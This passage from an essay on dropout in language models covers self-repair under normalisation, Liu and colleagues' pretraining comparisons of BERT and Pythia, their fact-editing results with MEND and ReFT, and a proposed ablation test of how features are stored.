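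Normalisation can produce some repair too. Suppose two heads each add 2 to the stream along the direction of the correct answer, and other components add 3 at a right angle to it. The stream is then (4, 3), which has length 5, so after normalisation the answer's score is 0.8 and each head contributes 0.4. Without the first head, the stream is (2, 3), which has length 3.6, and the score is 0.55. The remaining head contributes 0.55 instead of 0.4, although its output has not changed.

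Self-repair therefore does not require dropout, and it does not always mean that the network stores the same information twice. Dropout may still have made GPT-2's backup heads stronger or more numerous, but we cannot tell from the two studies whether it did, because their models also differ in size, training data and much else.

### Pretraining with and without dropout

Liu and colleagues made the more controlled comparison, training the same designs with different dropout rates. They used BERT, which learns to fill in hidden words, and Pythia models with 160 million and 1.4 billion parameters, which predict the next token. They tested rates of 0, 0.1 and 0.3, with an additional test at 0.15. They trained some Pythia models with dropout for only the first 35 per cent of training. Each model was trained on its text only once.

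Models without dropout did better on every measure of capability, including loss on unseen text. Without dropout, the Pythia models were better at choosing the grammatical sentence from pairs that differ in one detail, and the BERT models were better at answering questions after fine-tuning. The difference was small on a test of whether one sentence follows from another. Early dropout was also worse than none. In the 1.4-billion-parameter model, a rate of 0.15 did less harm than 0.3, averaged over three seeds.

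These results support training without dropout when a model goes through its data only once. They don't show whether dropout helps when the data is repeated many times. They also don't show what happened to individual neurons, since a model can predict text well whether or not its features are spread across many neurons.

Liu and colleagues edited facts in the BERT models to look for evidence about storage. They took facts that could be phrased in several ways, replaced the correct answers with wrong ones, and trained the models to give the wrong answers. They then tested the models on phrasings not used in the editing and on unrelated facts.

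One method, MEND, uses a small additional network to convert the gradient for a new fact into changes to the model's weights. After enough pretraining, MEND succeeded more often on models without dropout, and the difference was highly significant over five seeds. The other method, ReFT, leaves the weights unchanged and instead changes the model's internal activations within a small subspace. It worked equally well on models with and without dropout.

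Liu and colleagues suggest that dropout leads a model to store several independent copies of a fact, which would be harder to change together. Dropout encourages similar redundancy in smaller networks. This could also explain why edits fail on new phrasings, because if different phrasings use different copies, an edit might change only some of the copies.

But they did not look for copies, and easier editing has other possible causes. The models without dropout were better at language, so they may have been better at applying a new answer to unfamiliar phrasings. Comparing models with equal loss would help separate these explanations. The ReFT result also limits the claim, because any extra copies did not make every kind of edit harder.

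Editability is a poor measure of how many neurons carry a fact. Rotating a linear layer and its adjoining weights can spread a fact from one neuron to many, but gradient descent changes the network's output in exactly the same way with or without the rotation, so the fact is no harder to edit. An edit can also succeed by overriding a fact somewhere other than where the model stores it. *Does Localization Inform Editing?* (Hase et al., 2023) found that the layers that seemed to store a fact were not reliably the best ones to edit.

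A better test would be to remove neurons, heads or residual stream coordinates from models that differ only in dropout, and compare the effects. Liu and colleagues have released their pretrained models, so others could do this without training new ones. For the residual stream, they could remove randomly rotated directions as well as coordinates. If the models trained with dropout were better at tolerating the loss of coordinates but not of rotated directions, the dropout masks would have shaped the representation along the coordinate axes. If they were better at tolerating both, by the same amount, dropout would have made the stream more robust without giving its coordinates a special role.
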